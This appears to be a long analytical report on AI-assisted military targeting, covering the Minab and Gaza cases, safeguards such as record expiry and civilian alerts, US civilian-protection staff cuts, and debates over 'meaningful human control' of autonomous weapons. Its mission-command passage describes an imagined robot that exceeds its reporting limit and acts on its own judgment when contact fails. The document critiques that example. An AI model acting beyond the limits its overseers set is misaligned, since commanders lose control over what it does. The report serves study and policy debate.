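| Barisha | The judgement that the vehicle was a threat | More time watching the vehicle | Found the vehicle that people then misjudged |

A better image-recognition model could have prevented the Minab strike only if someone had used it to compare recent images with old ones. In Gaza, a more accurate Lavender would have put fewer civilians on the list, but it would not have protected the families of correctly identified fighters, because the threshold allowed 20 deaths. People chose that threshold, just as people in Washington loosened the rules for Somalia. Those choices may have led to more civilian deaths than the software's mistakes did, but nobody has the data to work out the proportions.

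No public measurement appears to show that AI reduced civilian harm in any of these campaigns. Shabibi found no evidence that it did in Somalia. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no figures.

The best evidence so far is a limited, anonymous account of a function that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike. The function re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This is promising because such a check might have found the school's website or the newer images. But the person didn't say how many anomalies it caught, whether any were civilian sites that the military would otherwise have struck, or how many it missed.

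## Limits that can be built into systems and operations

The staff who prepared the Minab strike had little time to check the target, but the false record had been in the database for years. Armed forces can build limits into databases, software, weapons and orders, so that civilians' safety depends less on a hurried reviewer noticing a mistake. Most of these limits have a military drawback, because they will also delay or stop some correct strikes.

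### Where the duty to check begins

The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Lawyers who write about AI decision-support systems have mostly applied this duty to the human operator, focusing on the operator's time, knowledge and bias. Wolf (2025) argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Israel Law Review) that the duty applies at every stage where a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians.

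The force first decides which groups or kinds of object it may lawfully attack. It then chooses which signs to look for and how to sort people, such as by having soldiers read files or software rank a whole population. The force then does the sorting, which ends with a person approving or rejecting each result. Finally, someone has to find the target and confirm that it is the right one.

Carelessness at one stage can undo careful work at another. In Wolf's example, a force gathers good evidence that a factory is a military objective, then orders its pilots to fly so high that they hit a similar-looking civilian factory instead. If the duty covered only the choice of target, the force would have complied with it despite bombing the wrong factory.

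Wolf considers it an early precaution to measure how often the chosen signs point to civilians, because without that figure nobody can tell how many people a further precaution would spare. The force may also have to choose better signs or a slower method that makes fewer mistakes. With Lavender, this would mean testing whether frequently changing phones distinguishes fighters from civilians in Gaza. An operator can't correct a bad choice of signs by spending longer on each name.

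This reading of the law is convincing, although Wolf derives it mainly from the rule's purpose. Older legal examples mostly concern whether an object counts as military, not whether the attackers have found the right object. Wolf uses the press account of Lavender as an illustration without accepting it as fact, and doesn't test any of the precautions.

### Limits set before use

Once a target record passes its expiry date, it can't be used until someone confirms it again. The database must hold the date of the last check, and the targeting software must reject any record past its limit. A one-year limit would have kept the Minab school off the first day's list unless someone had renewed the entry. But staff reviewed that building several times without correcting the record, so the rule would fail if renewal took only a click. Renewal should require a recent image and a written reason.

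These checks take staff time. If a force keeps 10,000 records and a proper check takes half an hour, a 90-day limit would require about 111 checks a day, enough to occupy seven analysts. A one-year limit would require about 27, which two analysts could handle. Checking 1,000 targets on the eve of a war would take 500 hours, so it is much easier to spread the work over peacetime.

Cross-checks compare a proposed target with other data. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes one such tool, the Collateral Concern Check, which Palantir showed to the magazine. The tool searches for schools, hospitals and homes within a set distance of the target. The search always includes the global no-strike list, but the customer chooses the distance, the other lists and the number of checks.

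That flexibility is also a weakness, because a force could run the check against very little data. The no-strike list was reportedly in the same database as the false Minab entry, so searching it alone might have found nothing. A public map or the school's website would have been a more independent check. Palantir's engineers suggest adding phone locations and recent photographs from social media and aid groups. An enemy could add a fake school to a public map, though, so a match should prompt someone to investigate rather than automatically ban the strike.

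In 2023, CNA, a US research organisation, described another source of independent data, the Human Security Information System, through which hospitals and aid groups would report their own locations in a format that military systems could import. A blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter secretly, would keep a history of the entries, but it would not prevent someone from entering a wrong address. The Trump administration has since dismantled USAID, the US aid agency that was leading the work, and there seems to be no public account of an armed force using the system in a war.

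The people who launch an autonomous weapon system can limit what it attacks, where, for how long and how many times. For example, they might restrict a radar-seeking drone to one type of military radar, inside a five-kilometre square, for 30 minutes. These limits would stop it from attacking an airport's radar, or from still searching for targets hours later when refugees have reached the area. They would not stop it from attacking the permitted type of radar beside a hospital. Jamming could also corrupt the drone's position data, so that it searches the wrong square. The military drawback is that the drone could not attack a radar that had been moved out of the square.

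A cap on the number of engagements matters most when one fault could affect all of them. In the earlier example, a program had a 5% chance of a fault that made all 1,000 of its assessments wrong, for an average of 50 errors. If the force acts on only 20 assessments and then pauses for a check that reliably reveals the fault, the worst case falls from 1,000 errors to 20, and the average falls from 50 to one. A ship facing 30 incoming missiles can't pause after 20, so a strict limit on target type suits its defensive guns better.

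### Limits during an operation

Software can withhold a recommendation when its confidence is too low. Wolf gives an example in which 99% of the people who show every sign of being a fighter are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every sign. In a city with 1,000 fighters, a rule requiring every sign would flag 500 fighters and about five civilians. The software in the earlier city example flagged 900 fighters and 990 civilians. The strict rule would flag about 985 fewer civilians but miss 400 more fighters.

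Real software may offer a much worse trade-off. The rule also fails if the scores are wrong, as they were in the overconfident Air Force system. Commanders who run short of targets may be tempted to lower the limit, so it makes sense to require senior approval for any reduction.

A low-confidence rule can't detect a family that arrives after the software has scored the target. In the CNA report *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) propose four alerts for problems they found repeatedly in past incidents. The failures and drawbacks in the table are inferred from how the alerts would work, not from tests.

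| Alert | What the software compares | How it can fail | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians entering the area | Live images of the target and its surroundings | People are indoors or hidden by cloud | The crew waits and the target may leave |
| Change since the damage estimate | Images behind the estimate and images from just before the strike | New residents leave no visible trace | Staff redo the estimate |
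| Wrong vehicle | The vehicle in view and the one tracked earlier | The two vehicles look alike | The crew has to identify the vehicle again |
| Protected symbol | Live images and signs such as a red cross | Most homes and schools have no such sign | An enemy can misuse the sign to delay an attack |

CNA adds that many modern battlefield sensors rely on infrared, which makes coloured symbols harder to see. The symbols would also be harder for software to detect unless it received ordinary colour images as well. The alert for changes might detect a new car outside a building, but before the Mosul strike it would have had no recent video because of bad weather.

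Whether crews keep paying attention to an alert depends on how often it gives false alarms. Suppose civilians walk into the danger area in 50 of 1,000 strikes. An alert that catches 45 of those cases and goes off by mistake in 5% of the other 950 strikes produces about 93 warnings, of which 48 are false. A crew might accept that, but with ten times as many false alarms it would probably start ignoring the warnings. CNA's analysis of more than 2,000 incidents shows which problems are common, but not how often an alert would interrupt strikes that harm no civilians, because it covers only cases in which civilians were harmed.

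There is little evidence that armed forces have adopted the alerts, and there appears to be no published measurement of their effect on civilian deaths. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they didn't see militaries seeking equipment for its value in protecting civilians. They mention one exception, Australia, whose forces had run field experiments showing that recognising protected symbols was useful, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates. They also judged that several of their ideas could have helped avert the 2021 Kabul strike, but they already knew what had gone wrong, which makes it easier to choose the right alert.

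Palantir's Target Workbench, a commercial product that the US Air Force uses, now includes something close to the first alert. Its optional AI tools detect civilians moving near a target, and a person confirms or rejects each detection. Air & Space Forces Magazine described a June 2025 demonstration, but its article reports no measured results and doesn't establish that crews use this function in combat.

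Even a perfect alert system does not help if nobody is watching the target when civilians arrive. A cruise missile that flies 400 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour is in the air for half an hour, long enough for a bus to stop at the target. A check just before launch will miss anyone who arrives during the flight. To protect them, the force needs a camera over the target and a link through which someone can divert or disarm the missile.

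Designers have to decide what the weapon does if the link fails. If it continues its attack, the enemy can remove the safeguard by jamming the link. If it disarms itself, jamming protects the target and may waste the missile. Designers face the same choice with a weapon that deactivates itself after a set time. A failed deactivation can also leave live explosives on the ground.

Holding off an attack sometimes does little harm. Houston Cantwell, a retired US brigadier general, was escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when it came under fire from a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman held off because they were worried about harming civilians. The gunfire didn't appear to be killing anyone in the convoy, and a gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, recalls a more consequential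 decision, when strict rules led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He asks how many people died as a result, but nobody can know.

### Limits after a strike

When investigators find an error, a log can help them identify other affected targets before anyone attacks those targets. The log should record the software version, the data behind the recommendation, the displayed score, what the reviewer opened and who approved the strike. A log that records only the approval would be nearly useless for this purpose. Detailed logs take up storage and create a security risk, because an enemy who obtained them could learn how the force finds its targets.

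Investigators must also establish who died, which often requires reports from outside the armed forces. Airwars tried to submit such reports to US Southern Command, which ran strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific. The command replied that it didn't have the infrastructure to handle them, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. Investigations take analysts and surveillance away from current operations, but a force that doesn't investigate can't tell whether its other safeguards work.

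Investigators' findings have to reach the database that planners use. If the analyst's 2019 note about Minab had reached it, the note could have frozen the target until someone resolved the doubt. One mistaken note can also protect a real missile store, so a freeze needs a deadline and a named person to settle the question.

After a serious error, commanders can suspend the system until engineers find the cause. This prevents the same fault from causing more errors, provided someone notices the first one. A full suspension during a battle may force staff back to a slower method, and if that method is less accurate, more civilians could die. A narrower suspension is often better. After Minab, for example, the US could have suspended strikes only on buildings whose records nobody had confirmed in the past year.

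US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). It isn't publicly known whether the command suspended any part of Maven in the meantime.

### The US programme to reduce civilian harm

Many of these safeguards need people whose main job is to look for civilians. The United States began building such a workforce in 2022, when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The programme placed specialists in the regional commands, and in 2023 the Pentagon opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and research. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Bowman, 2026) describes how the specialists watched people enter and leave a building, estimated how many civilians were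 nearby and asked whether a smaller bomb would be enough.

ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) puts the programme's cost at around $80 million a year, including $7 million for the centre. Some of its staff served as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes.

In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders whether to cut 65% of the civilian-harm programme's staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Nine chose the 65% cut, and the heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three options. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The Army's acting secretary disagreed and called the programme redundant.

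Hegseth cut more staff than the commanders wanted. By the start of the Iran war, the staff had fallen from just under 200 people (Bowman says more than 150) to about two dozen, some of them part-time. According to ProPublica, Central Command had 16 specialists, said it needed at least nine, and kept one. Truthout says it started with ten.

*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Before the cuts, it had trained 212 people from the commands and other agencies. It abandoned a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

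The Pentagon said it was reviewing the offices' structure and would build their work directly into the combat commands, according to a summary of a Politico report on the Czech site natoaktual.cz. That is hard to reconcile with leaving one specialist at the command that fought Iran. Service members now use Maven and another AI system, AskSage, to assess the civilian surroundings of targets. A defence official claimed that Maven offers a "better layer of protection", according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. The article gives no figures to support this, and at Minab Maven passed on an error that such an assessment should catch.

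The cuts plausibly contributed to the Minab strike, but this is unproven. A specialist who watched the building on a school day would probably have seen children. But with more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, each of the 16 specialists would have had over 60, and could have watched only those that someone had already marked as doubtful. Nobody seems to have measured how many civilians the programme protected before 2025, either. Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Turse that the centre had very little time to show its value.

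The programme may partly return. In April 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, proposed giving the centre 70 full-time staff and moving it from the Army to the Joint Staff. That would keep about 35% of the old workforce, the same share as the mildest option in the 2025 poll. At the end of August, Hegseth had not approved the proposal.

The United States sent no delegation when a civilian-protection group it had co-founded met at NATO headquarters in September, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026). The Straits Times reported that Central Command held its own symposium on reducing civilian harm in October, with some foreign allies present.

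### Whether precautions are feasible in a fast, large war

Deptula welcomes tools like Palantir's for counter-insurgency but says they wouldn't apply in a war with China. Forces in that war might face thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, including an invasion fleet at sea and commanders in deep bunkers with no civilians around them. The law requires only feasible precautions, and a commander could argue that very few are feasible at that pace.

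There is a strong argument that checks requiring staff time for every target are impractical at scale. Spending half an hour a day on each of 10,000 targets would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Live video may also be unavailable if enemy air defences keep drones away.

The argument that a larger war makes precautions less feasible is much weaker for limits built into the system. An expiry rule or a cross-check takes a lot of resources to set up and maintain, but few to run on one more target. Wolf reads "feasible" as a comparison in which a state must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military burden. He points out that halving a 20% error rate helps more than halving a 1% rate. That is true for each target, but the total benefit also depends on the number of targets. Halving a 20% error rate across 50 targets prevents five mistakes,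 while halving a 1% rate across 5,000 targets prevents 25. Under Wolf's test, a larger war can therefore make an automated precaution more clearly obligatory.

Analysts can also do much of the work of checking targets before a war begins. Deptula expects many of the targets in a war with China to be infrastructure, and buildings and bridges stay in place for years, which gives analysts time to check them. Some will have civilians nearby, as the naval base at Minab did. The attacker also often chooses the pace. A ship's crew can't postpone its defence against a missile, but the United States chose when to begin its campaign against Iran. A shortage of time that the attacker created seems a poor excuse for not looking at a recent picture of a fixed building.

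Wolf's test still leaves commanders a lot of discretion, and a commander under pressure may overestimate what would be lost by waiting. A force can reduce that risk by deciding in peacetime which checks must stay on however fast operations move, and who may switch off the others.

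## What "meaningful human control" means

"Meaningful human control" broadly means that people must have enough understanding, time and power over the use of force to govern it and answer for it. Definitions differ on how much is enough and who must have it. A commander who limits a weapon's targets, area and time has some control over it, even if nobody can call it back after launch. So does an officer who approves each target a program generates, even with only 20 seconds for each. The debate is about whether either of them has enough control.

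### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in an April 2013 paper on UK policy towards autonomous weapons. The group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) lists the 2013 paper's three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing each target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

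Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, notes in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that the group used the phrase in two ways. It first asked the UK to commit to meaningful human control over "individual attacks", which sounds like a rule for using weapons. It then asked the government not to develop systems that could attack without it, which turns the phrase into a test of what to ban. Horowitz and Scharre found a similar split among later writers. Some treat control as a way to ensure that people follow existing law, while others want it as an additional legal requirement, so that a weapon that met every existing rule could still be unlawful.

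By May 2014 "meaningful human control" was a major theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. That month the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), another campaign group, proposed stricter standards. They would require a commander to be fully aware of the situation in the target area, able to react to any change, and able to stop the attack quickly, with time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm. The UN negotiators have since switched to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the dispute is much the same.

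### Four cases

Four cases show what each definition would allow:

- **Ship's guns:** A warship's close-in guns fire automatically at incoming missiles while an officer watches and can switch them off.
- **Wide search:** A loitering munition searches a 20-by-20-kilometre area for enemy radars for nine hours.
- **Quick approval:** An officer approves targets that software has selected, at 20 seconds each, as one officer reportedly did with Lavender.
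- **Tight limits:** A commander launches a drone that can attack only one type of military radar, inside a five-kilometre square, for 30 minutes. Nobody can call it back.

### Informed decisions and tested weapons

Horowitz and Scharre start from weapons that armed forces already use. A fighter pilot may have a few seconds to fire at an aircraft that is too far away to see, relying entirely on sensors and computers. They consider the pilot to be in control. They contrast this with a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light comes on, which fires a weapon somewhere else. That person fires every shot but knows nothing about the targets. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that control has three essential parts:

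1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, give them effective control over its use.

Horowitz and Scharre argue that no single person needs to know everything about an attack. A pilot may rely on the planners and lawyers who chose the target, and each of them is responsible for their own part. Horowitz and Scharre also reject ICRAC's demand for a way to stop every attack, because even a thrown rock can't be called back. They argue that a definition that excludes most weapons in history can't be used to identify what is new about autonomy.

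The ship's guns pass this test. At least 30 countries had such defensive systems by 2015, and crews control them by setting the rules for firing, deciding when to switch them on and supervising them. The drone with tight limits also passes if the commander knows the square and the weapon well. Horowitz and Scharre don't discuss a nine-hour search, but the commander would need to know what might be near any radar in 400 square kilometres until the evening, and is unlikely to know that in an inhabited area. The officer with 20 seconds has more time than some pilots, but if the screen shows only a name and a score, the officer is in much the same position as the person watching the light.

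### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), bases its account on work about free will. In that work, people have "guidance control" over an action if it comes from a decision-making process that is their own and responds to reasons. The paper adapts this idea into two conditions for machines.

The tracking condition requires that a system "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". These reasons include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank. If an ambulance stops beside a targeted radar, a system that meets this condition will hold off, because the ambulance is a reason not to attack. The tracing condition requires that the system's conduct be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do and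 why that matters morally. That person can then properly be held responsible.

A system can track one person's reasons but not another's. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes proximal tracking from distal tracking, and warns that a system can do the first perfectly while failing at the second. For example, a munition might follow its operator's immediate instruction to destroy a radar (proximal) but not the government's wider aim of sparing hospitals (distal). *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, so a system can come closer to the standard without fully meeting it.

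Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expected autonomous weapons to fail the tracking condition, because they can't follow the reasoning the law requires or adjust to everything that matters morally around them. The wide search clearly fails. The drone with tight limits probably fails too, although fewer new reasons can arise in half an hour. Quick approval fails because the software responds to patterns of phone use, not to whether a man is a fighter, and 20 seconds is too short for the officer to judge that. It also fails the tracing condition if nobody involved knows how often those patterns point to civilians. The ship's guns do better because, in an otherwise empty sky, the approach of a missile is nearly the only reason that matters. If an airliner is nearby, the result depends on whether the officer switches the guns off in time.

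### Different levels for different weapons

A lawyer and a philosopher, Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, argue that no single level of control suits every weapon. They do insist that people always fill three roles. Someone must be able to prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, someone must be criminally responsible if the weapon does what would otherwise be a war crime, and a human being must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. Adapting a scale by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, they distinguish five levels:

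| Level | What the person does | What the software does |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the targets and starts the attack | Does not select targets |
| 2 | Chooses which targets to attack | Suggests targets |
| 3 | Must approve the targets before the attack | Selects targets |
| 4 | Supervises and can abort the attack | Selects and attacks targets |
| 5 | Sets the goals beforehand and then has no part | Selects and attacks targets |

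Levels 1 and 2 are the default. A weapon may operate with less human control only if states agree on an exception that specifies the weapon's targets, where it may attack them, and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest allowing level 4 only for defence against objects such as missiles. They would accept level 3 for targets that people chose during planning, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. They would also accept it in deserts or on the high seas if no civilians are there. Level 5 doesn't count as meaningful control unless the area and time are so restricted that each targeting decision can be reliably traced to a person.

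Amoroso and Tamburrini apply this strictly. Britain's Brimstone missile can search a "kill box" an operator has marked out and pick its own target there. They consider it borderline but wouldn't exempt it, because the missile makes the final selection. They note that an earlier version, which worked only this way, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could select the target with a laser.

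The ship's guns therefore pass at level 4, once states have agreed to the exception. The wide search fails. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry about weapons like the newer version of Israel's Harpy, which can search for up to nine hours, because an enemy can move a radar next to a school in that time. Quick approval is level 3, below the default, and the officer also lacks the understandable explanation that Amoroso and Tamburrini require. The drone with tight limits probably fails, because it can circle and wait for a target, which gives it more freedom than Brimstone.

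The default is cautious, but it gives a lot of power to any state that refuses to agree. Until states reached a consensus, even defensive guns that navies have used for decades would not meet the standard.

### Control before the operator arrives

Other writers look for control throughout a weapon's life. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides it among three groups. Designers choose the training data, the software and the display. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and set its limits. Operators guide, watch and stop it. In some ways operators have the least control, because they are tired or overloaded and the weapon may act too fast for them. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof similarly places control across the whole targeting cycle rather than at the moment of firing.

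*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* explains how the parts depend on each other. Knowledge of the weapon and the surroundings helps people choose a suitable weapon and control the conditions of its use. That makes the results more predictable, and it is fairer to hold people accountable for results they could predict.

Under this approach, the ship's guns and the drone with tight limits can both count as under meaningful human control if the earlier work was good. The wide search is doubtful because the commander's limits leave much open. The case of quick approval depends mostly on decisions made before the officer's review, such as how the developers labelled the training data and who decided that a sample check was enough.

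This approach fits the Minab case well, since the fatal mistake was already in a database years before the strike. But if control is spread across several hundred people, each can blame someone else, so the approach works only if each group has specific duties that investigators can check afterwards.

### Where the accounts disagree

Some of these verdicts are inferences, because the writers did not discuss every case.

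| Account | Ship's guns | Wide search | Quick approval | Tight limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC | No: too little time to deliberate on each missile | No | No | No: nobody can stop the attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes | Only with good knowledge of the whole area | No, if the officer sees little more than a score | Yes |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Yes, if only missiles are nearby | No | No | Probably not |
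| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Yes, if states agree | No | No | Probably not |
| Just Security | Yes, if well designed and commanded | Doubtful | Depends on earlier decisions | Yes, if well designed and commanded |

The largest disagreement is over tight limits, and much of it is about whether someone must be able to intervene after launch. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier reviews that found four common elements in existing definitions: trained and informed operators, a reliable weapon, a system of accountability, and both the means and the time to intervene. Horowitz and Scharre include versions of the first three but not the power to intervene after launch.

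Quick approval does badly under almost every account of meaningful human control, although it is the only one of the four cases in which a person approves every target.

### Can people control a weapon that nobody is watching?

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that some definitions of meaningful human control amount to weapons bans. Human Rights Watch, for example, has called for human control over individual attacks and not only over whole operations. Wood replies that this would rule out missile defences that nobody finds objectionable, and perhaps ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads. He adds that an "attack" can legally be a larger combined effort, not just a single strike.

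In Wood's view, human control depends on whether people set the rules that the weapon follows, not on whether they are present when it fires. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A careful commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still deployed. The commander could also require several sensors to agree before it fires, load a list of markings it must not attack, and have it switch itself off after an hour. Each limit rules out some unwanted outcomes, so those that remain are close to what the commander wants. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending".

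He contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to hand over their judgement. His main example is an AI decision-support system whose user defers to its recommendations. The user still makes every final choice but, in Wood's view, no longer has meaningful control. Good design and training can prevent this. Still, his argument implies that the commander who can't intervene may have more control than the officer who approves every strike, which reverses the usual ranking.

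Wood also argues against the tracking condition. A thermostat can't detect that a sick colleague is visiting and needs a warmer room, but its owner still controls it. If the owner forgets to turn it up, the failure is the owner's. Wood adds that the law has never required weapons to respond to moral reasons and requires only that people use them lawfully.

His argument depends on the people using the weapon acting in good faith and understanding its limitations, and on the weapon not learning after launch. He also says he is not arguing in favour of such weapons, which other rules may still prohibit.

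One reply is that many supporters of meaningful control don't hold the interpretation Wood attacks. Heather Roff, who helped develop the concept, has said that it was always about processes and rules that people create and govern, not direct physical control. Tracking can also be read more broadly. The Lieber Institute article quotes a version in which the "system" includes the operators and their displays as well as the machine. The thermostat and its attentive owner could then track the colleague's illness together, even though the thermostat can't do so alone.

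A more serious problem is that Wood's idea of control includes reckless use. He says a person who fires blindly into the air controls the gun but uses that control negligently. This fits ordinary speech, but it means we can infer very little about civilians' safety from the fact that someone controls a weapon. Their protection has to come entirely from the law's other rules and the commander's competence.

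Amoroso and Tamburrini would also reply that the commander can't foresee what will happen after launch. This objection is strong for the wide search and much weaker for the drone with tight limits. Suppose that a search encounters, on average, one radar of the permitted type beside a hospital for every 1,000 square kilometres searched for an hour. The drone covers 25 square kilometres for half an hour, or 12.5 square-kilometre hours, so it would encounter such a radar about once in 80 flights. The wide search covers 400 square kilometres for nine hours, or 3,600 square-kilometre hours, so it would encounter three or four on an average flight. The rate is invented, but whatever the rate is, the wide search would encounter 288 times as many of these radars per flight on average.

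Both sides accept that limits can be tight enough for meaningful human control, but neither gives a figure for how tight they must be. Wood has the better argument about the 30-minute drone, provided someone has looked at the square recently. His contrast with decision-support systems is less clear in practice, because the commander may well have chosen that square on such a system's recommendation. In that case, the commander had already handed over some judgement before the drone took off.

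### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They take control to mean direct oversight by a person who can intervene. They argue that this fails in war because an enemy can jam the communications link, and because waiting for a person wastes the speed that makes autonomy useful. They also find it odd to buy an autonomous system and then prevent it from acting autonomously.

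Their alternative comes from mission command, in which commanders explain what they want and why, set limits, and let subordinates decide how to do it. The researcher Kate Devitt had introduced the term for this alternative in 2023 with a different emphasis. She proposed specifying what a system may do in various situations through directives written in advance, like those in which patients state what treatment they would accept.

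Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with an imaginary robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to favour concealment over speed and to report back if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the path, and the detour would add 7%. The robot sends a request for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision after learning of it.

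That behaviour seems sensible for an ambulance but would be alarming in a weapon, because a drone that leaves its square to serve the commander's wider aims is no longer bound by the limit that made it acceptable. A human subordinate who bends an order understands its purpose and can face a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, although a commander can have confidence in a machine that has been tested and certified. They would hold the whole military unit accountable, which may leave no individual to answer for a wrong strike.

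Their criticism is also strongest against a narrow definition of control. Horowitz and Scharre already allow a commander to set limits, launch a weapon and then lose contact with it. "Command" mainly adds the machine's freedom to interpret its orders, and that freedom is what most needs testing before anyone gives it to a weapon.

### Whether a better word would help

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) blames the word "meaningful" for much of the deadlock in the UN talks. Some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer exercises control by writing the targeting code years earlier. He also finds the word too passive, because a force could satisfy the proposed rules with a responsible chain of command and an off switch, without anyone thinking hard about a particular attack.

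He suggests "mindful human control", under which the user must be present, conscious and undistracted, and must decide deliberately. Mindful users notice when they are too tired to judge, when they lack information and when prejudice may be affecting them. A display could help by making them check other sources for signs of civilians before they can approve an attack. Investigators could ask afterwards whether the user had met a reasonable standard of attention. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has made a similar proposal, "meaningful human deliberation".

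The proposal describes well what quick approval lacks. But Holland Michel calls mindfulness a measurable standard without saying how to measure it, and the term seems about as open to interpretation as "meaningful". Attention also can't make up for misleading evidence. Holland Michel writes that a mindful act can't be rushed. This is hard to apply to firing a ship's gun during a missile attack, though it could apply to the decision to switch the gun on.

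He accepts that it may be too late to change the vocabulary and proposes mindfulness as a standard instead. This is more useful than a new word, which wouldn't settle the talks because states that want to keep a weapon and states that want to ban it would disagree about what counts as mindful.

### Fewer errors, clear responsibility or human dignity

People also disagree about control because they want it for different reasons, and these reasons support different standards.

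One aim of human control is to reduce mistakes. In tests designed to fool it, image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a person would easily notice. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that even if machines became better than soldiers on average, they would still make some errors that a person could prevent. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day follow the law of armed conflict better than people do, because they don't feel fear or anger and could be programmed to hold their fire. He acknowledged that the technical problems were daunting.

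If only errors matter, people should have whatever role leads to the fewest wrongful deaths. Testing would have to determine that role, and in some tasks it could be none. Suppose a machine hits the wrong target in two of 100 attacks when it works alone, and in three when a human reviews its decisions, because the reviewer sometimes overrules it wrongly. The reviewer should then be removed, unless there is another reason to keep one.

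Responsibility could be that reason. The responsibility gap is the worry that an autonomous weapon could do something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, yet nobody would be guilty. A war crime normally requires intent or knowledge, but the commander didn't choose the target and the programmers couldn't have foreseen that battle. Horowitz and Scharre cite the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a real example of the problem.

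The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a conscientious commander would use such a weapon only where the conditions for a permissible attack are met. A commander who used it elsewhere would be responsible for the result. Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher, gives a more exact test, under which a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. The outcome can be a probability, since no commander can guarantee where every shell will land.

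Amoroso and Tamburrini object that commanders must then know that the real battlefield resembles the one they have in mind. In a crowded city full of other people's machines, commanders often can't know this, and could plausibly say so in court. The objection supports tight limits more than it supports live supervision, because a commander can know the conditions in a small area quite well for half an hour.

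*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) summarises another proposal, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's "war torts", under which a state would be liable for the harm its autonomous weapons cause even if no individual had criminal intent. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the idea that state payments could replace criminal trials, because only a trial condemns a person for a crime. But a legal system can have both, and state liability might be the only remedy for the families of people killed by an honest mistake.

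A human decision doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held responsible, either. People made the decisions aboard the Vincennes, and nobody was disciplined. A responsibility standard therefore has to specify who is responsible for what, and require that they have enough information and power to be blamed fairly, both of which the officer with 20 seconds to decide lacks.

The argument from human dignity applies even when a machine makes no mistakes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow holds that even in war we must recognise the people we fight as persons, and that a decision to kill must be compatible with that. When a machine selects someone, he argues, nobody has decided that this person should die, and that is deeply disrespectful even if the target is an enemy soldier and the killing is legal.

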